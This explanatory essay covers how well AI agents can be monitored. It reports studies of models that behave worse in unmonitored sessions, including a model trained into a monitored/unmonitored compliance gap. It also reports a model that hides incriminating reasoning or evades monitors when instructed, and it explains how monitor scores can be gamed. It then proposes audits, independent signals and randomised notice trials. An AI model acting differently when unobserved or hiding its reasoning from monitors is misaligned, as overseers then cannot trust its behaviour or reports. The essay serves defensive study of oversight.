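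OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The study found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

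*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports lower monitorability even in standard tests, where nobody encouraged the model to evade monitoring. Most of the evidence that Astra can go undetected comes from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. These tests show that Astra can evade monitoring when instructed to, but not how often a deployed instance would.

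OpenAI also found that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depend partly on written reasoning, some of the difference may be due to Astra's lower monitorability. Suppose an older model has 100 faults and a monitor catches 90, while a newer one has 50 and the monitor catches 35. Alarms would fall by 61% and faults by half, but missed faults would rise from 10 to 15.

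### Behaviour with and without monitoring cues

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues measured behaviour directly. They first gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, a strong goal of helping users and general knowledge of how oversight works, but no examples of behaving differently when unobserved. They then trained it in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that limited how much it could help. A file the model could read showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. The training rewarded good work and compliance with the rule, and every training session was monitored.

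The table gives the average gap between compliance in monitored and unmonitored sessions.

| Simulated job and company rule | Gap before reward training | Gap after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant: recommend the more expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| General assistant: withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points |
| Coding agent: do minimal work for free users | 1 point | 61 points |

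The reward could not prevent this gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance, because a model that complied only under monitoring earned as much as one that always complied. The reward alone did not cause the gap, since a control model without the implanted goal developed none in two of the jobs and only a limited one in the third, which the researchers attribute to the model following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight.

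The experiment shows that such a gap can grow during ordinary-looking training, but it does not show how often this happens. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to produce the gap, and the three jobs are variations on one conflict. The result reproduced fully on one other model, partly on a second and not at all on a third model family. The behaviour also did not carry over to separate tests of self-preservation. The unmonitored model's "violations" were ways of helping users more, such as recommending the cheaper plan.

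Models without such preparation usually respond less to being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) examined whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. They did so in 20.7% of trials normally and in 21.8% when told that someone was observing their reasoning. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 1,900 trials per condition, the data are compatible with an increase of nearly four points.

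Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found larger effects when they added different statements to harmful requests. Across 35 open models, average compliance was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. If the models had simply behaved better in tests, the statement that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance too. Both statements may just make a request seem more serious.

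The choice of score also affected the result. Scoring with a language-model judge gave a significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons between the original and altered wording, while a keyword count gave one in only a single comparison. Of the 15 correlations Nayan and colleagues tested between their measures of evaluation awareness, only one was significant. It was a strong correlation between how well a model recognised tests and how much it resisted the effects of altered wording. They conclude that no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in deployment. Most of the models were small, and the tests used single requests, so the effects could differ for agents.

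Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, varied the description of the audience in 100 debates between instances of GPT-5.2. A measure of vocabulary variety rose by 24.9% during debates in which the prompt said that university researchers were evaluating the instances and by 20.6% when it said that nobody was, but this difference was not significant. Vocabulary differed significantly only between the evaluated debates and debates for an audience that was not evaluating. This is evidence of a modest change in style, which could disturb a monitoring score based on wording, but not of hidden misconduct.

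### From test results to deployed fleets

A model may behave better or worse in tests than in deployment. Li and colleagues note that it may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Some experiments change a model's recognition of tests by altering its internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made misaligned actions more likely in honeypots, which are tests that offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which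 mentions of a test had little effect on behaviour. The effect probably varies with the model and the scenario.

These results are a good reason to distrust a clean score from an evaluation that models recognise as a test. They cannot give a misbehaviour rate for a deployed fleet, because the testers choose scenarios that invite misbehaviour, and real users seldom create such scenarios.

Evidence from deployment is more limited. OpenAI confirmed that the model reasoned about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. At the 0.01% rate, the marketplace would have about 50 such conversations an hour, plus any in which the model reasoned about grading or oversight without writing it down.

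Developers can check whether their tests look more artificial than real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested in safety tests and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar, except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The report cautions that a model may be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it.

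*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a comparison that uses real coding sessions from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. Some suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably suspect a test when given a high-stakes task that probably does not yet occur in deployment. The marketplace has an easier problem because it can base its tests on ordinary refund requests.

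### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer can avoid rewarding low monitor scores by keeping monitor output out of training, but this takes care. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how OpenAI accidentally gave some automated graders access to models' chains of thought (CoT), their written reasoning. A similar mistake at Anthropic affected 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

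OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. The reviewer says these results remove about 80% of the additional concern but do not exclude a narrower effect. For example, a model might mention a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might lower the reward only in those. For one model, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so 15 episodes in a million would be penalised. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) So few penalties might not change an average score, but in a very large training run they could still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal.

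Operators who rent a model can create the same pressure without training it. If the marketplace edits its prompts until alarms stop, or copies the memories of the instances with the lowest scores, it selects for low scores as well as good behaviour. OpenAI notes a similar risk when developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests and then optimise against them. An operator has to correct the faults it finds, so it should keep at least one monitor that never guides corrections and use it only to check whether those corrections worked.

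### Random audits and independent signals

Random audits can prevent misbehaviour from concentrating in unmonitored sessions. If the marketplace selects conversations for audit only after they end, an instance cannot detect during a conversation whether it will be audited. At 12 million conversations a day, auditing one in 1,000 means reading 12,000. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, the audits will find an average of 1.2 violations a day, and a week with no violations in the audited conversations would occur by chance about once in 4,400 weeks.

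This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only a fifth, they will find nothing in about 19% of weeks. Random selection improves coverage, but it doesn't help reviewers detect a fault that leaves too little evidence in the trace.

Using several signals can help detect such faults if the signals fail for different reasons. If three independent monitors each detect 80% of faults, only 0.8% of faults will escape all three. But if all three read the same written reasoning, and 15% of faults leave no evidence there, at least 15% will escape all three. The marketplace should therefore combine written reasoning with tool calls, system-level records and outcomes such as payments, which it can check against its bank's records. A payment that matches no approved refund can reveal a fault even if the instance's reasoning looks ordinary.

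An operator with access to a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six open models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a test prompt above a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. These classifiers are too inaccurate for alarms on individual sessions, but they do not depend on what the model writes. Training a model against such a classifier could make the classifier unreliable, so operators need to keep it out of training too.

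### A randomised comparison of monitoring cues

An operator can measure some kinds of reactivity by changing what instances read about monitoring while keeping the monitoring itself the same. The marketplace would randomly assign new conversations to prompts with or without a notice that staff may review the conversation. It would record every conversation and remove the notice from the traces before a judge rates them, so the notice cannot influence the ratings.

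The number of conversations required in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the violation rates in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The marketplace needs about 2,300 conversations per group to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

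Rarer faults require far more conversations. Distinguishing a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 conversations per group, which the fleet handles in under an hour but which people would need about 39,000 hours to review. A judge could review them instead, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, each group would need about 16 million conversations, or nearly three days of traffic for the two groups combined.

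The comparison should include prompts that do not mention monitoring. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that telling a subject that nobody is observing differs from never mentioning observation, because the statement introduces the idea of an observer. A false statement could also make it harder for instances to rely on their prompts later. Comparing a true monitoring notice with no notice avoids both problems. Another group could receive an equally serious notice about something else, such as the importance of accurate refunds, because Nayan and colleagues' results suggest that seriousness alone can change behaviour.

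If the groups differ, the notice changes behaviour, but the operator must still find out whether the cause is a change of tone or a strategic choice. If they do not differ, the instances may be unresponsive to monitoring, or they may infer that they are monitored from other cues that both groups share. The comparison also cannot reveal reactivity that came from training, because that affects every group equally. The operator needs evidence that was never used as a training signal to find it, such as customers' bank records.
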